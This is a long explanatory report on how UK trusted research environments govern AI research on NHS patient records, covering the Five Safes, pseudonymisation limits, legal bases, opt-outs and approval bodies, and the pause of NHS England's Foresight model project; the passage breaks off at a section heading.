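# Trusted research environments for health data: governing AI research on patient records in the UK

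## What trusted research environments are and what the Five Safes require

A trusted research environment (TRE) is a secure computing service in which approved researchers analyse sensitive data and take away only checked results. In the UK the data are often patient records: the diagnoses, prescriptions, test results and hospital stays that the National Health Service (NHS) records when treating people. Researchers log in and run their analyses on the service's own machines, and the records stay there. Goldacre and Morley (2022) note in *Better, broader, safer* that the Office for National Statistics (ONS) has run such a service since 2005, and that it is the only place where analysts may work on UK census data.

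The NHS in England calls a trusted research environment a secure data environment (SDE), and Scotland calls it a safe haven. *Machine learning models, trusted research environments and UK health data* (Kerasidou, Malone and colleagues, 2023) also lists the names "data enclave" and "research data centre".

Most TREs developed to support statistical research. A researcher studying whether a drug raises the risk of falls needs to take out a table or a graph, which staff can check first. Kavianpour, Sutherland and colleagues (2022) interviewed 22 TRE operators in the UK and abroad for *Next-Generation Capabilities in Trusted Research Environments* and found that their security processes and support for classical statistical studies were mature. But teams that train artificial intelligence (AI) models on patient records often want to take out the model itself, and Kerasidou and colleagues report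 that TREs increasingly receive such requests.

### Why nobody can call a copy back

The NHS sent researchers copies of patient data before TREs existed, and it still does so alongside them. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Data access policy update* (2023) calls this "data sharing", in which the NHS sends an extract of data to the requester, who analyses it on their own computers. The NHS removed names first and made the recipient sign a contract, but after that it depended largely on the recipient's word. Further copies are just as usable and leave no trace at the hospital or agency that supplied the data, so the NHS cannot tell from a signed promise of deletion whether other copies exist.

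Goldacre and Morley spoke to more than 300 people for a government-commissioned review, and more than one told them that "everyone has a secret laptop". They heard of analysts who moved person-level data to their own machines because the local IT department had blocked the tools they wanted. Others ran quick analyses without permission, for instance to see whether a project was worth a formal application. These accounts don't show how common such practices were, which would be hard to measure because the copies sat outside any system that could log their use. Kerasidou and colleagues cite a *BMJ* report that hundreds of organisations, including universities and companies, had breached their data-sharing agreements, some with little or no consequence.

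The copies also came from more than one place. Every GP practice and every hospital trust is a data controller, the organisation legally responsible for deciding why and how personal data are used. Practices approved exports one request at a time, and Goldacre and Morley found that data flowed out of local organisations through a large network that nobody had properly documented.

In a TRE, the records stay on a server and researchers work on them there, usually through a virtual desktop, which shows a remote computer on their own screen. Graham, Milne and colleagues (2022), in *Trust and the Goldacre Review*, repeat a common comparison with a reference library, where readers may consult the books but not borrow them. The operator can decide who enters, which data they see, what they do with the data and which findings they take out, and it can log all of this. Kerasidou and colleagues add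 that this model reduces the risk of disclosure but does not eliminate it.

### From the consulting room to the researcher's screen

Goldacre and Morley use an invented consultation to show what a clinical system holds after a patient sees a GP. In their example, a GP sees Mary Smith for cystitis at 10.31 am on 30 June 2021. The system then has separate rows for the infection, the trimethoprim tablets and the urine sample sent to the laboratory, each with a code, a time and a location.

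The next step is pseudonymisation, which removes or replaces direct identifiers. Software combines Mary's NHS number with a secret value called a salt and puts the result through a cryptographic hash, a calculation that is easy to run but very hard to reverse. The output is a pseudonym, something like 98A2U2T9E. Her name, address and exact date of birth are removed. Because the same number and salt always give the same pseudonym, her three rows stay linked, and rows from other sources can be linked to them.

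Linkage brings together records about the same person from different sources, such as GP, hospital and death records. It is simplest when every source uses the same number for each person. People in Scotland receive a community health index number at their first contact with the health service. *A National Network of Safe Havens* (Gao, McGilchrist and colleagues, 2022) describes how the regional safe havens use this number to link local datasets to national ones.

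Many government datasets have no such number. *Administrative Data Research Northern Ireland (ADR NI)* (O'Reilly, Bateson and colleagues, 2020) describes how statisticians in Belfast link records without one. They first pair records that agree exactly on every matching field, usually name, address and date of birth. They then try the remaining records on a looser key, such as the first two letters of forename and surname plus date of birth and postcode district. They accept a pair only if the key is unique in both datasets; otherwise they try the records on the next key. When they compared the results with existing high-quality links, match rates were usually above 90%, and in most cases more than 99.5% of the links agreed. Unmatched records are unlikely to be a random sample, since people who move house or change their surname are harder to match.

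Matching records requires names that researchers don't need, so careful operators have separate teams handle the matching and the research data. In Belfast, the matching team sees identities and has its own network and managers, while another team handles the de-identified research data. The matching team gives the other team a set of linkage keys on an encrypted USB device, then deletes the personal data. Scottish safe havens separate the roles of "indexer" and "linker" for the same reason.

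Researchers normally see a prepared extract, a dataset that staff have copied from clinical systems, cleaned, coded and linked. Each patient appears as a few lines in a table of perhaps millions. According to NHS England's *Secure Data Environment* page, its staff also minimise the data, giving each project only the information relevant to it.

### Why a history without a name can still identify someone

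Those few lines may still identify her. Harford (2022), in *How to save more lives and avoid a privacy apocalypse*, retells the best-known demonstration of this, by Latanya Sweeney, then a graduate student in the United States. There are about 60,000 combinations of sex and date of birth, and the broad ZIP codes (American postcodes) in the health data she examined held about 25,000 people each. If those people were spread at random across the combinations, roughly two in three would share theirs with no one else in their ZIP code. Sweeney saw that named voter records could be matched to supposedly anonymous medical ones. Only one medical record fitted the governor of Massachusetts, William Weld, and she posted him a copy.

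NHS pseudonymisation removes the exact date of birth, but dated medical events can still identify a patient. Goldacre and Morley give the example of a woman whose acquaintance knows her approximate age, her region and the months in which she gave birth. For many women that combination is unique, and anyone who finds the matching pseudonym can read everything else recorded under it. Press reports of a public figure's operation may make that person's records just as easy to find.

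Pseudonyms protect patients less when a dataset covers more of the population. If a snooper finds a single match in a dataset covering 5% of the population, there may be 19 other matching people in the remaining 95%, so Goldacre and Morley calculate that the snooper can be only 5% sure of having found the right person. If the dataset covers everyone, a single match is the right person. Pseudonyms therefore give the least protection in the complete national records that attract AI developers.

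It is much less clear how often anyone does this. Goldacre and Morley report cases of practice staff looking up former partners, and of NHS staff opening the records of celebrities and colleagues. These people had access to ordinary clinical or local systems. Some researchers told the review that no medical researcher had ever been caught misusing health data. Goldacre and Morley reply that this may or may not be true, because few researchers have had access and nobody audits a laptop as thoroughly as a police database. They say pseudonymisation has one real benefit, that an analyst scrolling through rows will not stumble on a colleague's pregnancy. They advise handling detailed national datasets as though the names were still attached.

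### The Five Safes

If pseudonyms alone cannot protect patients' privacy, other controls are needed. In the UK, these are usually organised under the Five Safes, a set of questions about projects, people, data, settings and outputs that the ONS introduced in 2003. The table lists the controls that O'Reilly and colleagues describe for the Belfast environment as it stood in 2020.

| | Question to settle | Typical control |
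|---|---|---|
| Safe projects | Is this a proper use of the data, with a benefit to the public? | An independent panel and an ethics committee approve the project, the data providers support it in writing, and the researchers commit to publishing |
| Safe people | Will these researchers handle the data responsibly? | Each takes a course, passes a test, signs a confidentiality agreement and names a guarantor at their institution |
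| Safe data | Could someone recognise a person in the data? | Separate teams handle identities and research data; researchers see only an extract made for their project |
| Safe settings | Does the place of access prevent unauthorised use? | Researchers use dedicated computers in one building, with staff supervising throughout |
| Safe outputs | Could the results reveal anyone? | Trained staff check every text, table and chart before it leaves |

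At the strict end, TREs supervise researchers constantly in a single room, but many let them connect from their own offices. Zhang and Kamel Boulos (2022), in *Privacy-by-Design Environments for Large-Scale Health Research and Federated Learning from Data*, describe a setting in which researchers test their code on artificial data and never see the real records. They also describe the airlock, a controlled point through which every file must enter or leave. Criminal law reinforces the training and signed agreements. Kerasidou and colleagues point to section 171 of the Data Protection Act 2018, under which a researcher who tries to re-identify people can face prosecution.

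Output checking is the review of every file a researcher asks to remove. It draws on statistical disclosure control, a set of methods, such as suppressing small counts and rounding numbers, designed to stop published statistics from revealing individuals.

The UK Health Data Research Alliance, a group of organisations that hold health data, later proposed two additions. Safe computing extends the idea of a safe setting to rented cloud servers, where the data must stay encrypted and unreadable to the cloud company's own administrators. Safe return covers findings that matter to an individual, such as an unexpected sign of disease. The TRE passes the result, still under its pseudonym, to the organisation that collected the data, which alone can identify the person. The person must have agreed to this beforehand. Kavianpour and colleagues call the expanded list the "Seven Safes".

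None of the five questions has its own pass mark. Kerasidou and colleagues quote a description of the framework as "explicitly relativistic, subjective and empirical", a way to frame a decision rather than a rule that settles it. A weak answer to one question therefore calls for a stronger answer to another. For example, Goldacre and Morley note that some remote-desktop TREs cannot easily restrict or detect misuse, so it helps to make the data safer by giving researchers a true random sample of patients instead of the whole population. Conversely, when a project needs every patient's full history, that access is easier to justify if the researchers work under close supervision and can take out only a few checked tables.

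Goldacre and Morley found very little applied research on how far removing detail from NHS records lowers the chance of re-identification, so the people who approve requests fall back on rules of thumb. An approving committee can therefore be right that a secure setting offsets the risk of using detailed data, but it can't say by how much.

### How the NHS came to adopt TREs

The NHS turned to TREs after two public failures. In 2013 it planned to collect coded GP records from across England, through a programme called care.data, and pass pseudonymised versions to approved users inside and outside the NHS. The programme collapsed after professionals, campaigners and patients objected. In 2021 the NHS tried a similar plan, the General Practice Data for Planning and Research programme. *Trusted Research Environment* (Affleck, Westaway and colleagues, 2022) reports that more than a million people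 registered a national data opt-out in one month. The opt-out lets patients in England stop their confidential information being used for research and planning, with some exceptions. The government suspended the collection that July. By the end of the year, about three million people had opted out of sharing across the two programmes. Goldacre and Morley judged that this was enough to make the data less useful for everyone.

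The second programme survived, at least as a policy, because of a promise that researchers would access national GP data only inside a TRE. *Better, broader, safer*, usually called the Goldacre Review, was published in April 2022 and argued for extending that rule to all large, detailed national datasets, except where patients have agreed to their data going elsewhere. Ben Goldacre also leads the team behind OpenSAFELY, one of the platforms the review presented as a model. That connection is relevant when reading the review, though the government adopted the general principle too. Its 2023 policy makes SDEs the main route to NHS data for research, with permanent exceptions for some legal cases and for studies whose participants consented to sharing, and a temporary exception for work that SDEs cannot yet handle technically.

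### Who runs what

England has the most environments. NHS England, which runs the health service there, counts 11 regional SDEs and its own national one. The national SDE holds coded data for the whole country on hospital care, prescribing, urgent care and deaths, according to NHS England's *NHS Research Secure Data Environment Network and NHS DigiTrials*. Local NHS organisations lead the regional SDEs, which hold more detailed data, such as scans and genomic data. The network covers 57 million people, according to NHS England's *SDE operational readiness report, Q4 2025/26*, but only around 30 million GP records were available through it in summer 2025, and the 12 environments differed in how ready they were. They hosted 559 research projects by December 2025, according to NHS England's *Data for Research and Development Programme* (2026), an evaluation that judged the programme's five objectives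 partially met.

The Goldacre Review recommended fewer than twelve TREs. Goldacre and Morley wanted no more than three national ones and as few local ones as possible, because each new one duplicates the risk and the paperwork. NHS England's evaluators defend the regional environments, arguing that local teams know how their hospitals record data. However, researchers who need data from several regions must make extra arrangements. A new Health Data Research Service is meant to connect the regional environments.

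OpenSAFELY is separate from the network. It is a source-connected environment, meaning that it runs analyses in or directly beside the system that holds the original clinical records. The trade news site Digital Health reports that Goldacre's team has run it on the GP data of 58 million patients.

Scotland has five safe havens. Public Health Scotland runs the national one on computers at the University of Edinburgh. Partnerships of NHS boards and universities run the four regional ones, which serve Grampian; Tayside and Fife; the west around Glasgow; and Lothian and the south-east. Gao and colleagues describe a trade-off between breadth and depth. The national haven covers nearly everyone in administrative datasets, while the regional ones hold laboratory results and heart scans that no national body collects. Together, the havens supported more than 1,000 studies in five years, most of them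 within a single haven.

A 2026 analysis by Nesta, an innovation charity, for the research funder Wellcome names the main data holders in the rest of the UK. Wales has SAIL, a databank of linked records at Swansea University. Northern Ireland has the Honest Broker Service for health and social care data, which is separate from the Belfast environment for government records described above. UK Biobank, a charity that is not part of any one nation's health service, holds health, genetic and imaging data on about half a million volunteers who agreed to take part in research, and offers researchers its own platform. Their consent gives it a different legal and ethical basis from a database of patients who were not asked, but participants' data was still listed for sale in 2026.

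### What it means to train a model

Machine learning, the branch of AI at issue here, produces a program by adjusting a large set of numbers, called weights, instead of by writing instructions. The weights start with more or less arbitrary values. During training, the computer feeds the model part of a patient's history and has it predict something, perhaps the next diagnosis. It compares the prediction with what happened and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this with other histories, millions of times or more. The result is a file of weights in which no row represents a patient and no single weight represents a diagnosis, because whatever the model has learned is spread across the whole set. Staff who can spot a count of two in a table have nothing comparable to look for in this file, yet it may still hold traces of individuals. Kerasidou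 and colleagues warn that an overtrained model's weights can correspond to the underlying records, and that a dishonest researcher could hide patient data among the weights.

### Trust, or a substitute for it

Graham and colleagues started a debate in the *Journal of Medical Ethics* about the word "trusted" by objecting to the Goldacre Review's claim that TREs earn public trust. They argue that to trust someone is to accept that they might let you down. Parents who watch a babysitter through hidden cameras get excellent evidence of how the babysitter behaves, but they are not trusting the babysitter. Similarly, a bank that buys a better vault makes the money safer without making its managers more honest. On this view, TREs secure the data and monitor its use, so the public does not need to trust researchers. Graham and colleagues support TREs but would call them "secure research environments".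 They think the label matters because people who believe they are trusting an institution will expect more of it. For example, someone may assume that no commercial company will get access, and feel betrayed on learning otherwise.

Affleck and three co-authors replied in *Trusted research environments are definitely about trust* that this is "fundamentally mistaken". They say that TREs remove some risks but leave other public worries untouched, and that a TRE gives people evidence to help them decide whether to trust the bodies holding their data. Their companion article points out that a person may accept that access is secure and still object to who receives it. They cite the unease over the American software company Palantir's role in NHS England's data platform. They also dislike the name, since trust is something others give, and suggest "controlled access data environment" instead.

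Jesudason, in *Verification and trust in healthcare* (2022), challenges the premise on different grounds, arguing that checking is itself fallible and so can never remove the uncertainty that trust requires. Jesudason also fears that TREs may become too big to fail, and then grow less candid about flaws in their own checks to protect the "trusted" brand. Survey evidence does not decide between these positions. The Department of Health and Social Care cites a finding that 86% of people were more comfortable with access through SDEs than with data sharing, but this shows only a preference between two options, which both sides would have predicted.

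Graham and colleagues are most convincing about the setting, because if researchers cannot copy the records, nobody has to trust them not to. Their argument is weaker for the choice of projects, where a committee must judge what benefits the public, and they concede that this may remain a matter of trust. The argument also assumes that someone can inspect what leaves the environment. Kerasidou and colleagues doubt that manual checks can do this for a trained model. Where they cannot, patients must again rely on the people who built the model and on whoever receives it.

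## Establishing the legal basis and getting approval for an AI project

Suppose a university team in England wants to train a model that estimates a patient's risk of having a stroke within five years. It needs GP records for blood pressure, prescriptions and diagnoses such as an irregular heartbeat, and the same patients' hospital and death records to show who later had a stroke. The team has to find out who controls the records, satisfy two separate bodies of law, and check that each dataset's permitted purposes include stroke research. It must then account for patients who have opted out and get approval from several committees.

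### Who controls GP records

Each GP practice controls its own patients' records, and England has thousands of practices. Instead of writing to each one, national projects usually depend on a Direction, a legal instruction from the Secretary of State telling NHS England to collect or analyse data for stated purposes. NHS England then issues a Data Provision Notice to practices. NHS England's *GPES Data for Consented Research Data Provision Notice* relies on section 259 of the Health and Social Care Act 2012, which lets NHS England require the data once it has a Direction.

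Who controls the data depends on whether the records move. During the pandemic, the NHS began collecting coded GP records each month from every practice in England. According to NHS England's transparency notice for these data (2026), each practice receives an invitation, which it must accept because it is legally required to supply the data. Its software supplier then extracts the records and sends them. The practice still controls its own records, but NHS England becomes a joint controller of the copy and decides which researchers receive it.

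OpenSAFELY leaves the records where they are, with the two companies that supply most GP software. NHS England's *Expansion of OpenSAFELY Analytics Platform* tells patients that GPs "will remain in secure control of your data". GPs do keep control in the legal sense, but they cannot refuse the stroke project once NHS England has approved it. One practice's *Privacy Notice* (2025) tells patients that the practice remains the controller but has to let approved users run queries. NHS England's *Expansion of the OpenSAFELY secure COVID-19 research platform* (2025), a letter to practices, gave them six weeks to instruct their supplier.

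### What data protection law requires

Data protection law, chiefly the UK General Data Protection Regulation (UK GDPR), covers information about identifiable living people, including pseudonymised records. The team needs a lawful basis under Article 6. Universities usually rely on carrying out a task in the public interest, and companies on their legitimate interests. Health data also need a condition under Article 9, because the law treats them as especially sensitive. The condition for research is Article 9(2)(j), according to *What are the research, archiving and statistics provisions?* (2026), draft guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator. A team relying on this condition must apply the research safeguards and show that its work is in the public interest.

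The *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* changed the data protection rules for research, with the main changes taking effect on 5 February 2026. The rules now cover "any research that can reasonably be described as scientific", whether it is publicly or privately funded, commercial or non-commercial. A company building a stroke model can therefore use them on the same terms as a university. Public health studies qualify only if they are in the public interest.

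It is less clear when building a model counts as research. ICO's *What is research related processing?* (2026), also a draft, proposes four criteria: a scientific objective, a scientific method, real uncertainty about the result, and knowledge that others could use. Uncertainty may be the hardest for AI developers to show, because the ICO would exclude work that merely customises existing technology, unless it is unclear whether the customisation is possible. A team that only adjusted an existing stroke calculator for local patients might fail this test, but a team that tested whether the full sequence of a patient's GP codes predicts strokes that current calculators miss would probably pass.

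In the ICO's example, a company studies why its face-matching algorithm is less accurate for some groups, then uses the findings to retrain it. The ICO would accept this as scientific research. It would not require publication, and it lists a patent application as evidence that others could use the knowledge. These criteria may still change. The consultation closed in May 2026, but Leiu (2026), in *ICO consults on draft guidance on anonymisation and pseudonymisation for research*, reported after 24 August that the guidance was still under review.

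GPs recorded the data to treat patients, so the team must also justify using them for another purpose. Under the new Article 8A, scientific research counts as compatible with the original purpose if the team applies the safeguards, but the team still needs a lawful basis. The rule does not cover data that a controller originally collected with consent as its lawful basis. In that case, the controller must generally ask for consent to the new research.

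The Act makes it easier to ask for broad consent at the start. Volunteers can agree to an area of research before researchers can specify every purpose, if this meets recognised ethical standards and volunteers can, where possible, agree to only part of the research. Someone could therefore consent to research on heart disease and stroke before anyone had thought of the stroke model.

Section 86 of the Act sets out the safeguards. The team must show that it cannot do the research without personal data, and it must keep the data to a minimum, for instance by using pseudonyms. It may not process data in a way likely to cause substantial damage or distress. It may not use the data to make decisions about particular patients, unless the work is medical research approved by an ethics committee. Training a model on old records involves no such decisions, but the team would need this exception to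 contact people the model had marked as high-risk.

Working in a TRE helps the team meet these requirements but does not remove them. Leiu explains that, in a further draft of August 2026, the ICO treats TREs as a way to reduce risk, not as a method of anonymisation. Organisations must still assess whether anyone could identify the patients. The ICO also advises particular care with free text and images, which can contain identifying details. According to A&O Shearman's *ICO launches consultation on draft guidance regarding anonymisation and pseudonymisation* (2026), researchers must remove personal data they do not need and be able to explain why they need the rest. The stroke team could probably justify dated blood pressure readings but would find it harder to justify every consultation note.

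### Why confidentiality needs a separate answer

The common law duty of confidentiality limits who else may learn what patients tell their doctors in confidence. A project can comply with the UK GDPR and still breach this duty. People often confuse the two because consent appears in both. A volunteer's consent to take part in a study usually satisfies the duty of confidentiality, while the university relies on its public-interest task as the legal basis for processing the data under the UK GDPR.

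The stroke team cannot realistically ask millions of patients for consent. If it needs identifiable records from practices and hospitals, perhaps so that another organisation can link them by NHS number, it can apply for support under section 251 of the National Health Service Act 2006. The independent Confidentiality Advisory Group (CAG) reviews the application, and the Health Research Authority, which oversees health research in England, decides whether to follow its advice. *Understanding the national data opt-out*, by NHS Digital (now part of NHS England), explains that this support temporarily lifts the duty of confidentiality. Data controllers, such as hospitals, may then disclose the information but can still refuse.

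Section 251 support is also narrow. The Confidentiality Advisory Group (2022) reviewed the Avon Longitudinal Study of Parents and Children, a long-running study of families around Bristol. Of the 13,238 participants contacted, about 44% had consented to the use of their linked records, and the researchers were linking health data for the other 56% under section 251. The group told the researchers, who had understood their support to cover linkage in general, that it covered only specific purposes, data sources, data items and data flows. It asked for amendments to cover a pneumonia study, a self-harm register and a heart dataset. It also questioned why, after around ten years of support, the researchers could not show more clearly how the public had benefited.

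An AI project's application therefore has to describe the model as well as the data. If the stroke team later wanted to add eye scans or retrain the model to predict dementia, it would need an amendment.

### How Directions limit what the data are for

The team might avoid a new section 251 application by using GP data that a Direction already makes available, but its project must then fit the purposes in that Direction.

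NHS Digital's *COVID-19 Public Health Directions 2020* (2020) took effect on 17 March 2020 and allowed data collection for purposes connected with the pandemic, including research. That April, the British Medical Association (BMA) and the Royal College of General Practitioners (RCGP) backed the collection of GP data as a "tactical solution" for the emergency. UK LLC's *General Practice Extraction Service (GPES) Data for Pandemic Planning and Research* describes a dataset of 261 million GP entries on about 203,000 people in long-term studies. Researchers could use it only for work related to COVID-19. The stroke team could not use such data unless it changed its question, perhaps to strokes after COVID-19 infection.

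The Direction behind OpenSAFELY's expansion suits the project better. *Summary of NHS OpenSAFELY data analytics service pilot directions 2025* (Gray, 2025), a paper for NHS England's board, lists research among the permitted purposes, along with clinical audit, service evaluation and health surveillance. Projects for planning or public health need separate agreement from the Department of Health and Social Care (DHSC), NHS England and the GPs' representatives. The stroke team's purpose is therefore acceptable, but its method may not be, because only "aggregated and anonymous" results may leave the platform. A stroke score with 20 weights might count as an aggregate result. It is harder to argue that a neural network with millions of weights does, and Gray's summary contains no rule for it. The pilot also ends on 31 March 2027 unless the Secretary of State extends it, which leaves little time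 for a team applying in late 2026.

The third Direction reuses the pandemic data. Since 10 February 2026, NHS England has had a duty to set up a service that shares GP records with approved studies (Gray, 2026, *Summary of GPES Data for Consented Research Directions 2026*). It may share records only for participants who gave explicit consent, or who cannot decide for themselves and can lawfully be included under the Mental Capacity Act 2005. In March 2026, UK Biobank, Our Future Health (another large volunteer study) and Genomics England (which holds genetic data) were seeking approval. NHS England had audited how each obtained consent. The studies may pass the data on to other researchers only through a secure data environment.

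The stroke team could therefore apply to UK Biobank for linked records once the service supplies them. The team would have far fewer patients, and UK Biobank's volunteers tend to be healthier than the general population, so the team would need to test whether the model works for people who did not volunteer.

HDR UK (2026), the national institute for health data research, welcomed the Directions because GP records capture early signs of disease that hospital records miss, such as small changes in blood pressure. The campaign group medConfidential objected to the change of purpose, arguing in *Moving Parts* that ministers broke a promise to use the data only for the pandemic, and that people may not believe similar promises in the next pandemic. Digital Health News reports in *Pandemic data to be accessed for non-Covid related research* that GP representatives also feared a loss of trust,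 and that the DHSC replied that data would be shared only with explicit consent.

Consent is a good answer to the worry that researchers will study people against their wishes, but it does not address medConfidential's concern about precedent. *GP Data for Consented Research Service* describes the change as a new purpose for data NHS England already collects. A later Secretary of State could add another purpose in the same way, so a Direction limits researchers much more firmly than ministers. The Health Bill could concentrate these powers further. As Leiu (2026) explains in *Health Bill*, the version introduced in May 2026 would abolish NHS England and transfer most of its functions to the Secretary of State and local health boards.

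### When a patient's opt-out counts

One of the two ways patients in England can object is to register a Type 1 objection with their GP practice, which stops the practice from sharing identifiable records for purposes other than care unless the law requires it. The law required practices to supply the pandemic data, but NHS England agreed to respect Type 1 objections. NHS England acknowledges in its transparency notice for the consented research service that, as a result, the GP records of people who registered an objection will be missing from the service even if they gave UK Biobank explicit consent, because NHS England never collected those records.

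Patients can also register a national data opt-out. Under NHS Digital's guidance, if the stroke team relies on section 251 support, the organisations supplying data must first remove the records of everyone who has opted out. CAG can recommend an exception in exceptional circumstances, according to NHS Digital's *When does a national data opt-out apply?* The opt-out does not apply if patients have consented to the project, if the law requires the disclosure, or if the data meet the ICO's standard for anonymisation, since they are then no longer confidential patient information.

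These exemptions can work together. A practice must send an opted-out patient's record to NHS England if a Direction requires it. NHS England may then be able to release an anonymised version without applying the opt-out. For the pandemic data, it decides case by case whether to apply the opt-out.

OpenSAFELY has its own exemption from the national data opt-out. Its *National Data Opt-Outs* explains that a project can still choose to leave out patients who have opted out. The software includes these patients only for projects whose permission is recorded in a published file, so anyone can check which projects use these patients' data.

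Supporters of exempting de-identified data from the opt-out can argue that the opt-out exists to protect confidentiality, which an analysis does not breach if nobody can recognise a patient in it. The exemption also keeps the records of people who opt out in the data. If these people differ from other patients, a stroke model trained without them may predict their risk less accurately. The UK Health Security Agency's *Approval standards and guidelines* includes a similar exemption for de-personalised data that meet the ICO's standard.

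Opponents doubt that detailed records can meet that standard. NHS Digital's *Patient data and confidential patient information* warns that removing identifiers is not enough. Ben Goldacre repeated his review's warnings about pseudonymisation to MPs (Out-Law News, *Health data use undermined by pseudonymisation shortcomings, says Goldacre*). When a member of an NHS England public panel asked in February 2026 whether the opt-out covered pseudonymised data, the DHSC replied that this depended on ICO guidance (NHS England, *Health and Social Care Data Public Panel minutes and action notes*, 2026). The ICO's August draft does not treat data as anonymous simply because they are in a TRE, so an organisation cannot justify the exemption on the basis of its secure setting alone.

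The rule may also differ from what patients believe they have chosen. medConfidential puts the national opt-out rate at 5%, but says closer to 20% of people tell pollsters they think they have opted out. Its *HDRS could be good* (2026) calls for an opt-out that covers all research and planning. The exemption is easiest to defend for OpenSAFELY, where researchers never see the records, and hardest to defend for an extract containing years of detailed history on each patient, which the stroke team would ideally use.

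Understanding Patient Data's *Single Patient Record Second Reading Briefing* (2026) reports that the government is reviewing the opt-out and may reform the 2002 regulations that support section 251.

### Who can refuse the project

The team now has to apply for approval. The data it has chosen determines who reviews the application, but any research using the pandemic GP data needs approval from a research ethics committee.

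| Reviewer | What it would consider for the stroke model | What it can refuse |
|---|---|---|
| Research ethics committee | Whether the study is ethical and treats patients fairly | Ethical approval |
| Confidentiality Advisory Group | Whether the team really needs identifiable records without consent | Nothing directly; it can advise the Health Research Authority to refuse section 251 support |
| A study's data access committee | Whether this is a proper use of its participants' data | Access to that study's data |
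| Advisory Group for Data | Whether the request meets NHS England's standards | Nothing directly; it can advise NHS England to refuse |
| Public Benefit and Privacy Panel (Scotland) | Whether the benefit to the public justifies the use of NHS Scotland data | Access to the data, or to particular fields |

NHS England's Data Access Request Service normally handles requests for its data, from the first enquiry to the destruction of the data. Its staff check that applicants have a legal basis and have asked for no more data than they need, and they look more closely if an organisation's involvement might worry the public. The Advisory Group for Data and a patient group then advise on any request for individual records. For the pandemic GP data, NHS England also consults the BMA and the RCGP.

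Because the Advisory Group for Data only advises, NHS England can overrule it. For the pandemic GP data, NHS England has committed to first seeking guidance from the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on patient confidentiality, or advice from CAG.

NHS England tells OpenSAFELY applicants to contact the OpenSAFELY team first, because someone must check that the project is technically feasible. According to OpenSAFELY's data access agreement, the Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford, which built the platform, then approves the user, and NHS England approves the project. *OpenSAFELY data extraction*, guidance from Londonwide LMCs, a body representing London GPs, adds that NHS England must consult the BMA, the RCGP and the Advisory Group for Data on each study.

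Studies such as UK Biobank control access to their own data, and their procedures vary. In the Bristol study, an executive team reviews every proposal. Researchers must show that their use of the data is appropriate and ethical, that it will clearly benefit the public, and that they will publish the results. medConfidential says that UK Biobank replaced an application form of three and a half pages with a single page that leaves out most of the questions. A shorter form gives the committee less information unless staff ask for more, though the review isn't necessarily weaker.

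In Scotland, the Public Benefit and Privacy Panel decides on uses of NHS data beyond direct care. *A large dataset of brain imaging linked to health systems data* (Camilleri, Gouzou and colleagues, 2026) describes the panel's review of a project to predict dementia from brain scans. Each scan comes with dozens of labels, such as the hospital or the type of image, and each label needed approval. The researchers therefore received the approved labels in a separate file. The panel treated the dementia study and the pilot of a reusable brain-scan database as separate applications, although both used the same data. Camilleri and colleagues accept that such approvals are necessary but warn that they can seriously delay or deter research.

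If the stroke team wanted to include Scottish patients, it would also have to apply to this panel. Section 251 support and the national data opt-out are part of the English system, so approval in England would not cover Scottish patients' records.

### What reviewers ask about the model

Most of these checks cover who wants the records, why, and how many fields they need. The checks work fairly well for a stroke model with one stated outcome, because a reviewer can ask why the model needs a patient's blood pressure or smoking history and expect a specific answer.

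That question is much harder to answer for a general-purpose model, which learns from whole medical histories to predict many different events. Almost any field might improve some prediction, so a requirement to use the minimum data does not set a clear limit. The developers also may not know all the model's uses. The 2025 Act allows volunteers to consent to a broad area of research, but a Direction with a narrow purpose offers no similar flexibility. This problem was central to the dispute over Foresight, a general-purpose health model that NHS England paused in 2025.

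Another difficulty arises if the stroke team finishes its work and a second team wants to adapt the model to predict dementia. The second team may not need to open the original records, so it might not have to submit a data request. The Data Access Request Service's process ends when the data is destroyed, but NHS England's notice on the pandemic GP data does not mention trained models. Whether a duty to destroy data covers the model depends partly on whether the model is itself personal data.

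The same notice does not cover taking a model out of the environment. The 2026 Directions require approved studies to give other researchers access to GP data only through a secure data environment, but Gray's summary does not address models trained there. The stroke team should therefore raise the matter in its application. The team could name the single outcome that the model will predict, state whether the weights will leave and who will receive them, and promise to seek fresh approval before anyone retrains the model for another disease. If the team waits until training is finished, it may not have permission to take the model to a hospital.

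## How the Foresight project came to be paused

Foresight is an AI model that predicts the next event in a patient's medical history. Researchers at University College London (UCL) and King's College London trained it inside NHS England's secure data environment (SDE) on the records of about 57 million people. The records included GP data that the NHS had collected for COVID-19 purposes. The researchers announced the project in early May 2025, and NHS England paused it on 29 May, after GPs' representatives objected that they had not known about it. The GPs doubted that the project had the right permission, but did not allege that any data had leaked.

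### What the researchers built

Foresight is based on the design of Llama 2, an openly available language model from the technology company Meta, according to ZME Science. A language model learns to predict the next word in a text, and Foresight learns in the same way to predict the next code in a medical record. The researchers trained Foresight from scratch instead of starting from Meta's trained model, so everything it learned about illness came from NHS records. Ellershaw, Tomlinson and Dobson (2025) explain in *Foresight*, a set of slides about the project, that they gave the model's 243 million weights random starting values.

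The researchers first turned each patient's history into a sequence of tokens from a vocabulary of about 40,000. Some tokens stand for a diagnosis, an operation or another coded event. Others place events in time, so the model can track a patient's age and handle years it did not see in training. Training took four days on eight graphics processors. To make a forecast, a researcher gives the model someone's history so far, and the model generates a possible continuation, one event at a time. The researcher repeats this many times. If 5 out of 100 continuations include a heart attack within a year, the estimated risk is 5%.

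Sources differ on the size of the training data. NHS England's *Foresight AI case study* gives more than 10 billion events between November 2018 and December 2023, or at least 175 per person. The slides give about 8 billion events from eight datasets. A project poster, *Foresight-SDE*, gives 13 billion events from 51 million patients. These figures may come from different stages of the work. The researchers wanted records from the whole population because smaller datasets contain too few people with rare diseases or from minority groups.

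Unlike the single-outcome stroke model, Foresight can estimate the likelihood of any event in its vocabulary, so its link to COVID-19 depended on how the researchers used it. They planned to test its predictions for about 1,500 diseases over the 30 days after a COVID-19 infection and over the whole of 2023. The slides describe this as measuring the direct and indirect effects of COVID-19. The 30-day test clearly concerns the virus, but the one-year test is hard to distinguish from ordinary disease prediction, because the pandemic affected almost everyone's care in some way.

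Ellershaw and colleagues also wanted to show that the NHS could train AI on national data, and to stimulate debate about how it should use its data to improve care for all patients. These wider aims gave GPs a reason to ask whether COVID-19 was the purpose of the project or mainly the condition for getting the data, although researchers may reasonably hope that a COVID-19 study will have wider uses.

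### How one agreement covered 71 projects

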